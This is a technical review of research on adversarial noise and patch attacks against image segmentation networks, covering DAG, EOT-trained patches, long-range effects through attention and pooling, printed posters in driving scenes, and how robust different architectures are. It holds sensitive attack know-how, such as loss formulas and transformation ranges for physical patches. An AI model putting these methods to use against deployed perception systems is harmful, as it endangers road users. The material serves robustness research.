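Xie and colleagues ran DAG on 736 validation images from PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They attacked two fully convolutional networks, FCN-Alex (built on the early classifier AlexNet) and FCN-VGG (built on VGG16). Each had two versions, trained on 9,610 and 10,582 images. The table gives the mIoU, measured against the correct maps. The last column is for a control experiment in which they shuffled the finished noise before adding it.

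| Network | Training images | Clean | DAG noise | Same noise, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 9,610 | 48.04% | 3.98% | 48.04% |
| FCN-Alex | 10,582 | 48.92% | 3.98% | 48.91% |
| FCN-VGG | 9,610 | 65.49% | 4.09% | 65.47% |
| FCN-VGG | 10,582 | 67.09% | 4.18% | 67.08% |

FCN-VGG performs much better than FCN-Alex on clean images, but the attack reduces both to about 4%. The attack took an average of 54 rounds on FCN-VGG and 32 on FCN-Alex.

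According to a footnote in the paper, Xie and colleagues left pixels whose correct label is background unchanged when they computed the noise, to keep the program simple. The attack behind these numbers therefore changed the labels of real objects and did not try to put objects on empty background. It probably did nothing to protect the background either, because if a background pixel has its own class as its "false" label, its two scores cancel out and it adds nothing to the loss.

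This could also explain the remaining 4%. The mIoU is an average over 21 classes, including background. If every object class fell to an IoU of 0 while the background kept 86%, the mIoU would be 4.1%, almost exactly the result for FCN-VGG. The remaining score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model still recognised any objects. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has no background class, and Poursaeed and colleagues lowered an FCN-8 network's mIoU on it to 0.4% using untargeted noise made for each image at ε = 20.

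The mIoU does not show which false labels the objects received. Xie and colleagues define the permutation over all 21 classes, so an object class has a one in twenty chance of getting background as its false label. Other pixels may have been labeled background by accident, as pixel B was labeled person. Some objects may therefore have disappeared from the map instead of being relabeled as other objects, and finding out how many would require a separate count of each outcome.

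Leaving out the background may also make an attack look stronger. *SegTrans* (2025) studies attacks on models whose weights the attacker does not know. On both PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, it reports a significantly higher success rate for samples without background than for samples with it. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) also targeted only non-background pixels when it applied DAG to whole-brain scans.

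### What shuffling the noise proves

To test whether these networks would fail under any noise of the same strength, Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of each image's finished noise and added the result to the same image. They did this three times and averaged the scores. Reordering changes only the arrangement of the noise values, so the largest pixel change, the average pixel change and the total energy stay the same.

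FCN-VGG scored 65.47% with the shuffled noise, 0.02 points below its score on clean images, and FCN-Alex's score did not fall. The strength of the noise therefore cannot explain the fall to 4%. The damage depends on which pixels change in which direction.

The shuffling control breaks up the noise's local pattern and also destroys its alignment with the objects in the image, so it cannot show which matters more. Adding one image's intact noise to a different image would separate the two effects, because it would preserve the pattern without the alignment. The universal patterns of Metzen and colleagues suggest that a pattern can work without matching the details of any one scene, but they computed those patterns for that purpose and on street scenes.

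### How strong the noise was

DAG sets no limit on the total change to a pixel value. Each round changes a value by at most half a level, so 200 rounds could change it by 100 levels, and the average of 54 rounds for FCN-VGG could change it by 27. The actual changes were far smaller, because successive rounds seldom push the same value at full strength. In the printed example of the dog, no value changed by as much as 10 levels. The root mean square change to a pixel, with its three colours taken together, averaged about 0.7 of a level over the test images for both networks.

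Saving the attacked image in an ordinary file would round away many changes this small, because such files store pixel values as whole numbers. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that none of the attacks they compare, including DAG, produces valid 8-bit images. Xie and colleagues found that cutting values off at 0 and 255 had little effect, but they do not mention rounding.

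Rony and colleagues also found that the program Xie and colleagues released for DAG does not follow the stopping rule in their paper. The paper's rule is to continue until every target pixel is wrong, but the program stops at 99% because the last few pixels often stay correctly labeled for hundreds of rounds, particularly in large street scenes. If the original tests used this program, the claim that fewer than 1% of images failed to converge means that nearly all images reached 99% of target pixels wrong.

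DAG also uses more noise than necessary, because it adds up gradients until enough pixels are wrong and doesn't then reduce the noise. Rony and colleagues tested attacks on a newer network, DeepLabV3+, using PASCAL VOC images. To make 99% of pixels wrong, including background pixels, the largest change to any pixel had a median of 5.69 levels with DAG and 0.32 with their own attack.

An attack can also relabel an object with a visible patch instead of noise over the whole image. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) reuses DAG's loss to compute such patches. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a printed patch that made a model label a real blue cylinder as a cube.

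### Letters, circles and stripes

Xie and colleagues also made networks mark things that were not in the picture. In one example, noise on a photograph produced a map with the letters "ICCV", the name of a computer vision conference. In another, the network marked objects in a chosen shape on an image that no person could recognise. Further examples from FCN-Alex show a circle, a diamond, a square and stripes.

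In the most elaborate example, Xie and colleagues computed one noise pattern that made FCN-Alex output the text "ICCV" and another that made FCN-VGG output "2017", then added both to the same photograph. Each network's output showed its own text, with slightly jagged edges, in pixels labelled "bus", a class picked at random.

These pictures show that an attacker can make a model output a shape that is not in the image, but the paper gives no success rate for them. The mIoU figures don't measure how often this works either, because those tests left the background alone and accepted any wrong label, whereas a legible letter needs the chosen label inside its outline and background outside it.

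### Adding pedestrians and moving them

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, measured how well an attack can add objects. They argued that most attacks wreck the segmentation map so badly that anyone would notice, and tried to produce false maps that look plausible. They tested three attacks on pedestrians and riders in street scenes, again with noise over the whole image at ε = 10.

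Each attack has its own rule for drawing the target map from the model's prediction:

- **Vanishing** gives each pedestrian pixel the class that the model ranked second at that pixel. Fischer and colleagues used the nearest other class instead.
- **Embedding fake labels** takes the outline of a person from an outside source, places it in the predicted map and labels the pixels inside it "person".
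- **Displacing** combines the two, so that the real pedestrians disappear and false ones appear elsewhere.

In all three, the remaining pixels keep their predicted labels. An attacker could combine these steps into more complicated changes to a scene.

Like Poursaeed and colleagues, Chen and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to produce the noise for each image in one pass. The training program adds the generator's noise to an image, runs the attacked model and compares the output with the target map. It then adjusts the generator to reduce the difference, while the attacked model's weights stay fixed.

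They also trained the generator to predict the image's correct segmentation map, because they reasoned that both tasks need the same knowledge of where things are in the scene. Without this extra task, the share of pedestrian pixels that vanished fell from 74.71% to 62.87% on Cityscapes, and by 8 to 12 percentage points on the other two collections.

The main tests used FCN-8 networks and three collections of street scenes. In each cell below, the first number is the share of targeted pixels that the attack relabeled, and the second is the share of all other pixels that kept their labels.

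| Attack | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 74.71% / 91.40% | 66.56% / 97.09% | 68.39% / 96.41% |
| Embedding | 91.27% / 92.76% | 68.69% / 92.46% | 78.67% / 88.62% |
| Displacing | 67.73% / 88.74% | 66.54% / 90.58% | 56.07% / 85.42% |

Embedding worked best on Cityscapes, where the model labelled 91% of the intended pixels as a person who was not there. Calling the attack "stealthy" overstates the result, though, because if the false person covers 1% of the image, labels also change on about seven times as many pixels elsewhere. Whether anyone would notice depends on where those errors are, which these figures do not show.

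Displacing had the lowest scores on all three datasets, although on BDD100K it changed almost the same share of intended pixels as vanishing. The attack has to remove an object from one place and make it appear in another, and a single percentage doesn't show which part failed. In Chen and colleagues' example, three false pedestrians appear while parts of the real ones remain. A planner that received this map would have extra pedestrians to avoid, which is a different danger from missing real ones.

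### Is adding harder than hiding?

Chen and colleagues found it easier to add objects (embedding) than to remove them (vanishing). With the same noise budget, type of network and generator, embedding changed a larger share of the intended pixels on every dataset, by 16.6 percentage points on Cityscapes, 10.3 on Mapillary and 2.1 on BDD100K. Embedding also did better when they attacked two versions of DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes with a larger generator. The overall success rate was 87.42% for embedding and 84.36% for vanishing on the smaller version, and 96.80% and 89.92% on the larger.

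They suspect that adding a figure is easier because the attack can ignore the context, whereas the labels that replace a vanished person have to blend into the surroundings. They also suggest that a figure that doesn't fit the scene makes the labels around it harder to preserve. Their results support the second idea on two datasets: adding a figure preserved less of the rest of the map than removing a person did, by 4.6 points on BDD100K and 7.8 on Mapillary. On Cityscapes, adding a figure preserved slightly more.

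The comparison has a weakness, though, because the vanishing attack in the main table was far from the best available. When Chen and colleagues used a generator about 50 times as large, vanishing changed more than 96% of the intended pixels on Cityscapes, above the 91% that embedding reached with the small generator. They give no figure for embedding with the large generator against the same network. The step-by-step attack of Fischer and colleagues had also hidden over 85% at about the same budget. The gap of 16.6 points may therefore be due as much to the small generator as to a difference between the two tasks.

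The two attacks also target different pixels. Vanishing must remove whatever pedestrians are in the scene, including distant ones a few pixels wide, while embedding lets the attacker choose the outline and position of the added person. Chen and colleagues do not report how large the added figures were, and a large figure in an easy position could raise the score for embedding without any help from the context.

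Other experiments are less suitable for the comparison. In *Attack-SAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried both tasks on the promptable model SAM. When they used noise of at most 8 levels to remove outlines, the masks before and after the attack overlapped by an average of 4.87%. They also made the model output false masks, including hand-drawn shapes at random positions and masks from other images. They judged that this worked properly in most cases, which is too loose to compare with the figure for removal.

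Rony and colleagues compared two goals on the same PASCAL VOC models. The first was to label the whole photograph as background, which hides every object. The second was to make at least 99% of pixels wrong, which also requires adding false objects all over the background. On DeepLabV3+, the largest pixel change their own attack needed had a median of 0.25 levels for the first goal and 0.32 for the second. They attribute the small values for hiding to background already being the most common class. The first goal therefore leaves most labels unchanged, while the second changes nearly all of them.

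Patches can also add objects. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes IPatch, a method that can insert an object or a custom shape into the segmentation map away from the patch. The survey does not compare inserting objects with hiding them.

A fairer test would use two photographs of the same street from the same position, one with a pedestrian and one without. The attack would have to turn each photograph's map into the other's, so adding and removing the pedestrian would mean relabeling the same pixels. None of these studies did this.

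## How can a patch change the labels of pixels it does not cover?

A patch changes labels elsewhere in an image by disturbing the context that the network uses to choose them. If a network uses the whole street scene to label one pixel, a pattern on a billboard can affect the label of a car several lanes away. How far the effect reaches depends heavily on the network. In tests on driving scenes, most of the effect disappeared when the patch was a physical object instead of pixels pasted into a photograph.

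### Replacing pixels and counting the damage elsewhere

Image-wide noise adds a small amount to every pixel value. A patch replaces all the values in one region:

x̃ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

Here x is the photograph, z is the pattern, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask r is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, so the first term supplies the patch and the second the untouched photograph. *CertMask* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, uses this formula and allows z to take any value, which in an ordinary image file means anything from 0 to 255.

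A patch hides whatever was behind it, so the model is likely to mislabel the covered pixels even if the pattern is random. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) therefore left those pixels out of the loss and counted only the pixels outside the patch.

They also changed how the remaining pixels share the gradient. With the usual loss, a pixel's gradient grows as its correct class becomes less probable, so an untargeted attack spends much of its effort on pixels that are already wrong. Nesti and colleagues computed one gradient for the pixels that are still correct and another for those that are already wrong, scaled both to the same length, and combined them:

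g = γ · g_correct / ‖g_correct‖ + (1 − γ) · g_wrong / ‖g_wrong‖

In the preferred version, γ is the share of outside pixels that are still correct. At the start of an attack, when perhaps 80% are correct, the correct pixels get a weight of 0.8, and this weight falls as the attack succeeds. On ICNet, this loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images. The usual loss was still improving slowly after 200 passes, or nearly six hours.

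*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this by ignoring pixels the model already mislabels, much as DAG does.

### Making one patch work from many viewpoints

The camera in a moving car sees the same billboard at a different size and position in every frame. Expectation over transformation (EOT) prepares the patch for this by averaging the loss over random changes. For an untargeted attack, Nesti and colleagues write the objective as

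δ* = argmax_δ E[ L( f(x̃), y ) ]

where δ is the patch, f(x̃) the model's output for the patched image, y the correct map, and E the average over photographs, placements and changes in appearance. At each step, the attacker pastes the current patch into several photographs with random changes, averages the gradients with respect to the patch, and adjusts its colours. Features that work only at one size or in one position tend to cancel out in the average.

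*AdvScene* (2026) lists rotation, scaling, shifts in position, and changes in perspective and brightness as common choices. The table gives the purpose of each change and the range that Nesti and colleagues used for EOT.

| Random change | What it imitates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The patch appearing in another part of the frame | Up to half the patch's width and height from the image centre |
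| Size | A nearer or more distant camera | 80% to 120% |
| Noise | Imperfections of the camera sensor | Standard deviation of 5% of the pixel range on photographs, 10% for the simulator |
| Brightness and contrast | Weather, shade and time of day | 10% for the simulator, none on photographs |
| Rotation | A tilted camera or poster | None |
| Perspective | A flat surface seen from one side | None |

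Printing adds further constraints. Nesti and colleagues penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) also considers ink colours, for patches seen from above.

Wide random ranges make the patch harder to compute, since one pattern has to work in very different situations. *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) addressed this by widening the range gradually. The test used 70,000 street photographs and a patch designed to make the model label the middle of the image as a tree, wherever the patch was. Training began with the patch near one position, and the permitted distance from it grew by one pixel each time the success rate reached 25%. This method reached the full range within about an hour and then outperformed training on the full range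 from the start by a margin of 35%.

Shekhar and colleagues use a weaker method that they also call EOT. They rescale, crop and flip the photograph, then paste the unchanged patch at its centre, arguing that the patch should work regardless of how the scene looks. But when a real camera moves further away, the patch shrinks in the image along with the scene, so their method leaves out the changes that matter most outdoors.

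### Three ways for influence to cross the image

An ordinary convolution passes information only between neighbouring cells, so a patch's influence spreads layer by layer and fades with distance. Newer networks add shortcuts between distant cells because distant context helps them label objects correctly.

A *dilated convolution* leaves gaps between the cells it uses. A three-by-three window normally covers a square three cells wide, but with one-cell gaps it covers a square five cells wide. It still uses nine values, so each output depends on a wider area without extra computation.

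*Pyramid pooling*, the basis of the PSPNet network, averages the network's internal values over large regions, up to the whole image, and supplies those averages to every location. If a patch covers 4% of the locations and raises one internal value by 25 at each of them, the average over the whole image rises by 1, and every location receives that altered average. Extreme values inside the patch therefore help even when the patch is small. Mirsky found that patches worked better when their pixel values could go outside the range 0 to 255, which is impossible for a printed patch.

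*Attention* lets each location take information directly from any other. The network computes a score Aᵢⱼ for how relevant location j is to location i, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and mixes the information vⱼ accordingly:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Aᵢₖ)

If 1,024 locations have equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.1%. If a patch raises one location's score by 7, that location's weight rises to 52%. A patch can therefore supply about half of the information used to label a pixel on the other side of the image, because weights depend exponentially on scores.

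These connections explain how a patch can affect distant pixels, but the patch must also supply information that the network uses to label them. Mirsky argues that a patch works by imitating contextual clues, such as water near a boat, which raises a model's confidence in recognising the boat. In those tests, a patch could not create distant objects on a blank image, presumably because the false clues had no scene to build on.

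### Hiding cars without touching them

*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) gives the clearest evidence that the attack works through context. Nakka and Salzmann added noise of limited strength only to pixels of static things, such as roads and buildings, and tried to change the labels of moving objects, such as cars, so the altered region never overlapped the target region.

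They made the target map with the nearest-neighbour rule, using only static classes as replacements. They also used the confidence threshold of Metzen and colleagues, but set it to 0.3 instead of 0.75. They tested 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the picture, and kept the noise a minimum distance from every moving object. The table shows the share of moving-object pixels to which the model assigned the target label.

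| Network | Main source of context | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary convolutions | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolutions | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pyramid pooling | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Attention | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

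The attack stopped once it had changed the labels of 90% of the target pixels, so the three networks at 90% might have done even worse if it had continued. A larger minimum distance leaves the attack fewer pixels to alter, which may explain part of the decline along each row. It cannot explain the differences between networks, because they all faced the same restriction.

The plain FCN is almost immune to noise 50 pixels away, probably because a pixel's influence falls with distance along the bell-shaped curve that Luo and colleagues measured, so pixels that far away affect a label too weakly for limited noise to change it.

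Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks, because the context that improves their accuracy also spreads the effect of the noise. Their scores support the role of context better than the link to accuracy. DRN is slightly less accurate than the FCN but easier to fool from a distance, while DANet is only one point more accurate but far easier to fool.

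They also searched for the places where noise does the most damage. They divided the static area into blocks of 120 by 60 pixels, added a penalty that pushed the noise in most blocks to zero, and recomputed the attack using only the most effective blocks. With noise in about 5% of the static area, the attack still relabelled 44% of the target pixels on PSANet and 21% on PSPNet and DANet, compared with 1% on the FCN. They suggest that a small sticker could hide moving objects from a network. The experiment does not establish this, because they computed the noise separately for each image and could spread it over several blocks.

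Their universal version, a single rectangle of noise at the centre of every image, is closer to a real sticker. They computed it on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others. The attack was untargeted. For each rectangle size, given as a share of the image, the table shows the share of all pixels whose label changed.

| Network | 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
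| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

These figures include the pixels inside the rectangle. At the largest size, up to half of the FCN's changed labels could lie under the noise, and in the printed example the FCN's errors stay in the attacked area. The paper stresses that 2.3% of the image is enough to attack both PSANet and PSPNet, but PSPNet lost only 11% of its labels at that size. The noise was also strong. In the versions used to test detectors, the largest change was 30% of the pixel range, or about 77 levels.

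### Writing a chosen class somewhere else

Disrupting distant labels is easier than controlling them. In *IPatch* (preprint 2021, journal version 2023), Mirsky tried to make a model output a chosen class at a chosen place with a patch elsewhere in the image. In the preprint, Mirsky tested this on CamVid, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, at 480 by 360 pixels. Mirsky trained 37 models from five architectures (Unet++, Linknet, FPN, PSPNet and PAN) and eight encoders, and attacked 32 of them directly. Mirsky attacked the PAN models only with patches computed on another network.

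The loss covers only the target region, so labels elsewhere in the map, including those around the patch, may change. An attack counts as successful if the model assigns the chosen class to at least 80% of the target region. The scores exclude images where the region already had that class.

Mirsky studied size and distance on the most accurate model. Each image had its own patch, which took three minutes to compute. The target was usually a 20-by-20-pixel square near the centre.

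- **Patch size.** The patch had to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide to fool the model, or roughly 2% to 3% of the image. At 100 pixels, between 5% and 6% of the image, nearly all attacks succeeded.
- **Distance.** Moving the patch from the centre towards the bottom right corner made little difference for the first 62% of the way. Beyond that, attacks that wrote "tree" or "sky" became much weaker, probably because that corner offers little context related to trees or sky.
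- **Target size.** Aiming at a square three times as wide as the intended one improved the result inside it. Very large targets came out patchy, and very small ones demanded too much precision.

The chosen class mattered as much as the geometry. Road was the easiest label to produce, and the model already predicted it at the target location in 77% of clean images. But the patch could also produce pavement, building and tree there, although the model predicted these in only 1.4%, 0.3% and 0% of clean images. Almost any area below the horizon was easy to turn into road, but a building was hard to produce at the top centre. The patch seems to exploit what usually appears in each part of a street scene, and it often enlarges a neighbouring region instead of creating an isolated object.

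Next, Mirsky trained one patch per class with EOT, varying its width from 50 to 80 pixels and its position within the bottom right quarter of the image. How well the patches worked on images not used in training depended heavily on the class. The success rate for "tree" was 98%, up from 50% for patches made for single images. (The preprint prints 0.98%, which must be a typo, since the text describes the result as an improvement.) For "building" the rate fell from 65% to 25%, and the patch for "car" did not work on new images. The headline figure of up to 93% is an average over the four classes that worked best.

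Every model Mirsky attacked was vulnerable for at least one class. FPN and Unet++ were the most susceptible and PSPNet the least, but PSPNet was among the easiest networks to attack in the tests by Nakka and Salzmann, and Nesti and colleagues found the same with free pixel values. A patch trained with EOT and covering 3.8% of a Cityscapes image reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 23%, compared with 73% for a random patch of the same size. The attacks' different goals may explain the disagreement. Pooling over the whole image spreads the same altered average everywhere, which helps to disrupt the whole segmentation map but is poorly suited to producing one class in one small square. Mirsky also tested only ten images and four classes per model, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

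A person looking at the output map would probably notice the attack, because wrong labels appeared around the patch. When Mirsky also required the rest of the map to stay the same, the patch had much less effect on distant labels. Mirsky suggests that someone could hide a dark patch in the empty margin of a medical scan, or add buildings to satellite and drone footage, but the experiments cover only street scenes.

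### How much can a small patch control?

Even a tiny patch can change the output over a large area. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) replaced a 2-by-2-pixel square on the headlight of a parked car in a Cityscapes photograph, which changed the output of a DeepLabV3 network at 7,461 pixels. They computed the patch for that one image with full knowledge of the network, so the result shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

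They then asked whether a patch could produce any map the attacker might want. A region of W by H pixels with D classes has D^(W·H) possible maps, but a network can produce only as many maps as it has distinct ways of responding to the patch. For this network and a 2 by 2 patch, they calculated an upper limit of about 10^584 responses. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, an attacker could therefore choose every label freely in a square of at most 21 by 21 pixels (441 in total), even though the patch disturbed 7,461.

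Counting the possible patches gives a stricter limit. Four pixels with three colours have 12 values, and if each can take 256 levels, there are about 10^29 different patches. At a given position in a given photograph, each patch produces one label map. Producing every possible combination of labels on 23 pixels would require more maps than that, so the attacker can fully control at most 22 pixels.

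This limit still leaves room for useful attacks, because an attacker needs only one suitable map. Kontár and Horváth say that their proof does not rule out hiding a person or inventing an object, and one of their patches removed a pedestrian from a Cityscapes map. Because of the limit, a success rate for one target is weak evidence that a patch of the same size would work for another.

### Attention and newer networks

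Since these experiments, many segmentation models have replaced most of their convolutions with transformers, which use attention throughout. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan and colleagues compared models with and without attention on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes. They placed a 150-by-150-pixel patch in the lower right corner and used DAG to steer the whole output towards a false map. One kind of false map kept every outline but relabelled each class in the picture as a class that was not there. The table shows how closely the output matched that map.

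| Backbone | Attention | mIoU with the false map |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 6% |
| PoolFormer, a transformer with pooling instead of attention | None | 10% |
| Swin, a transformer | Within local windows | 29% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with an added attention layer | Whole image | 40% |
| ViT, the original vision transformer | Whole image | 75% |

PoolFormer, a transformer without attention, resisted the patch about as well as the ResNet, a convolutional network. Adding attention to a convolutional network made it much easier for the patch to control. This suggests that attention makes models more vulnerable, though the models also differ in other ways. A second set of scores in the paper differs by a few points for some models, but the order of the models is the same.

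Further tests on SegFormer, another transformer, support this explanation. The patch worked nearly as well from any corner (47% to 49%) as from the centre (52%), as expected if distance hardly matters. When Yuan and colleagues capped each of the model's attention weights at 0.3, the match with the false map fell from 49% to 34%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. This drop suggests that the patch's influence travels mainly through attention.

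The scores measure only agreement with the attacker's map. A low score for ConvNeXt means the attacker failed to control its output, but the patch may still have caused other errors.

Newer tests on street scenes only partly match earlier results. Shekhar and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of seven networks, with each patch covering 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. SegFormer, the only transformer, had an mIoU of 81% with a random patch and 45% with the optimised one, a drop of 36 points. Five of the six convolutional networks lost between 4 and 13 points, but the sixth, BiSeNetV2, lost 39. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that patches cause only local damage in convolutional networks, but damage confined to the area around such a small patch could hardly have cut BiSeNetV2's score by more than half.

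In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch of the same size to attack both SegFormer and a convolutional network, and placed it where SegFormer was least certain. SegFormer lost about 7 points and the convolutional network about 14, and the errors centred on the patch in both. SegFormer probably lost less than in the 2025 test because the patch had to work against two networks. The researchers also had to shrink the images for SegFormer, which makes the scores hard to compare. So the older finding that wide context can carry a patch's influence still holds, but knowing that a network is a transformer is not enough to predict how much damage a patch will do.

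Promptable models such as SAM are harder to judge, because the recent attacks on them used noise across the whole image, which cannot show how far a patch's effect would reach. *Robust SAM* (2025) computed noise that works for both point and box prompts, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* describes earlier attacks that disturb only the image encoder, so that the prompt no longer matters. That encoder is a vision transformer, so a patch could in principle affect distant pixels through its attention too. SAM's masks have no class labels, as *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) points out, so a patch could at most make a mask vanish, move or change shape.

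### From the screen to the street

All the results so far come from patches or noise that researchers inserted into image files. Nesti and colleagues moved from digital patches to a physical one in three stages. They first pasted patches into Cityscapes photographs. They then placed patches on billboards in CARLA, a driving simulator that determined the viewing angle, distance and light in the new images, and finally printed a patch.

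They computed patches in three ways. The simplest used a fixed position and no random changes, the second used EOT, and the third used the exact position and angle of one billboard in the simulator. The table gives the average loss of mIoU, in percentage points, compared with a random patch. The averages are calculated from the published scores and cover three fast networks (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) and, in the simulator, three billboards. All patches are 300 by 150 pixels.

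| How they computed the patch | Pasted into photographs | On simulated billboards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, no EOT | 19 | 0.4 |
| EOT | 13 | 5 |
| Exact geometry of one billboard | Not tested | 6 |

The patch that did the most damage on photographs had almost no effect in the simulator. Patches made with EOT did somewhat less damage on photographs but kept more than a third of that damage on the billboards. Even with the exact geometry, no network lost more than 13 points at any billboard. The comparison is rough, because Nesti and colleagues retrained the networks for the simulator and the billboards took up varying shares of the frame, but the gap between 19 and 0.4 is too large for these differences to explain. The simulated billboards were also huge, at 7.5 by 3.75 metres.

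Nesti and colleagues printed a patch as a 2 by 1 metre poster, about a fourteenth the area of the simulated one. To compute it, they collected 1,000 images by driving through their city with a dashboard camera, then used EOT against ICNet. In the published example, the poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around it, but not in distant parts of the street. A random poster did not have this effect. The effect also weakened as the camera moved away. They give no score for this test, so it is unknown how much weaker the attack was on the street than in the simulator. The difficulties they list are finding a quiet street corner where the model worked well, the cost of printing, and changing weather. They conclude that these networks are fairly robust to real-world patches and question how much practical danger such patches pose.

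*Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises its patches as manhole covers and reports that they worked against segmentation and depth-estimation models in simulated driving.

Kontár and Horváth did get a printed patch to work, but on a much easier task. They trained a small U-Net on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. When they pasted patches into 100 of these pictures, 95% of the output pixels changed as intended. They computed the printed patch on simulated images of one arrangement of objects, with random viewing angles, distances and lighting. They also averaged neighbouring patch pixels so that the pattern did not depend on fine detail. When they attached the printout to a real blue cylinder, the network labelled the object as a cube.

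The patch sat on the cylinder, so its effect had to reach only the rest of that object, a much shorter distance than from a billboard to a car. The paper shows one photograph of the result and gives no success rate. Kontár and Horváth call for tests on more samples and more complex scenes.

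## Does the design of the network make it harder to fool?

Some networks keep more of their accuracy under attack than others, but design alone has given little protection against strong noise. The main early evidence comes from Arnab and colleagues, who attacked eight architectures with noise over the whole image. They measured how much accuracy each network lost overall, so their results do not show how easily an attacker could hide a chosen object or add a false one.

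### Eight networks and four attacks

Arnab and colleagues tested segmentation models on 346 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and 500 Cityscapes street scenes, the latter reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels. They tested only FCN-8, PSPNet and DilatedNet on both sets. They tested DeepLab v2, SegNet and CRF-RNN only on the photographs, and E-Net and ICNet only on the street scenes.

They ran the single-step attack (FGSM) and its iterated form, each in an untargeted version and in one that pushes the prediction for every pixel towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They tried eight noise limits from ε = 0.25 to ε = 32. At the largest limit, the iterated attacks took 36 steps of size 1.

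Since the networks differ in accuracy even without an attack, the main score is relative:

IoU ratio = (IoU on attacked images) / (IoU on clean images)

Both are mIoU scores against the correct map. A ratio of 100% means that the attack did no overall damage. A network with a higher ratio can still produce worse maps. On the photographs, single-step noise of ε = 8 left SegNet with a ratio of 23% and a version of DeepLab v2 with 21%, but DeepLab v2 produced the better maps (an IoU of 13.9% against 9.7%) because SegNet was much worse before the attack.

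### Residual connections and accuracy

A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to its output, so that information can bypass the layer. The classifier ResNet-101 has these connections throughout, while the older VGG16 passes everything through each layer in turn. Arnab and colleagues tested FCN-8 and DeepLab v2 with each classifier as the *backbone*, the part that extracts features from the image. The table gives IoU on the photographs at ε = 8, from their supplement.

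| Network | Backbone | Clean | Single step, untargeted | Iterated, untargeted | Iterated, towards least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | VGG | 43.0% | 9.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| DeepLab v2 | VGG | 66.9% | 13.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| FCN-8 | VGG | 68.7% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| FCN-8 | ResNet | 68.8% | 32.0% | 14.2% | 18.2% |
| DilatedNet | VGG | 70.4% | 17.2% | 11.9% | 5.6% |
| DeepLab v2 | ResNet | 73.3% | 27.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
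| DeepLab v2, multiscale | ResNet | 73.9% | 39.2% | 20.9% | 15.5% |
| PSPNet | ResNet | 75.9% | 29.2% | 7.8% | 11.1% |

The two versions of FCN-8 make the best comparison because their clean scores are almost equal. The ResNet version did clearly better under all three attacks, but it lost this advantage at ε = 0.25. At that level, untargeted noise left the two versions at 55.9% and 55.7%, and noise aimed at the least likely class hurt the ResNet version more.

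Arnab and colleagues conclude that networks with residual connections are inherently more robust, though they leave the reason open. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because ResNet-101 also differs from VGG16 in depth and other respects. PSPNet also fits the conclusion poorly, since it has a ResNet backbone but kept only 10% of its clean IoU under the untargeted iterated attack, the lowest share in the table.

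PSPNet was also the most accurate network on clean photographs. Multiscale DeepLab v2 was two points less accurate, yet it had the higher IoU under attack in 29 of the 32 combinations of attack and budget. The three exceptions were all single-step attacks towards the least likely class, at ε = 8 and above. More accurate networks tended to be more robust, so the most accurate network is a reasonable first guess for the most robust one, even though PSPNet was not the most robust here.

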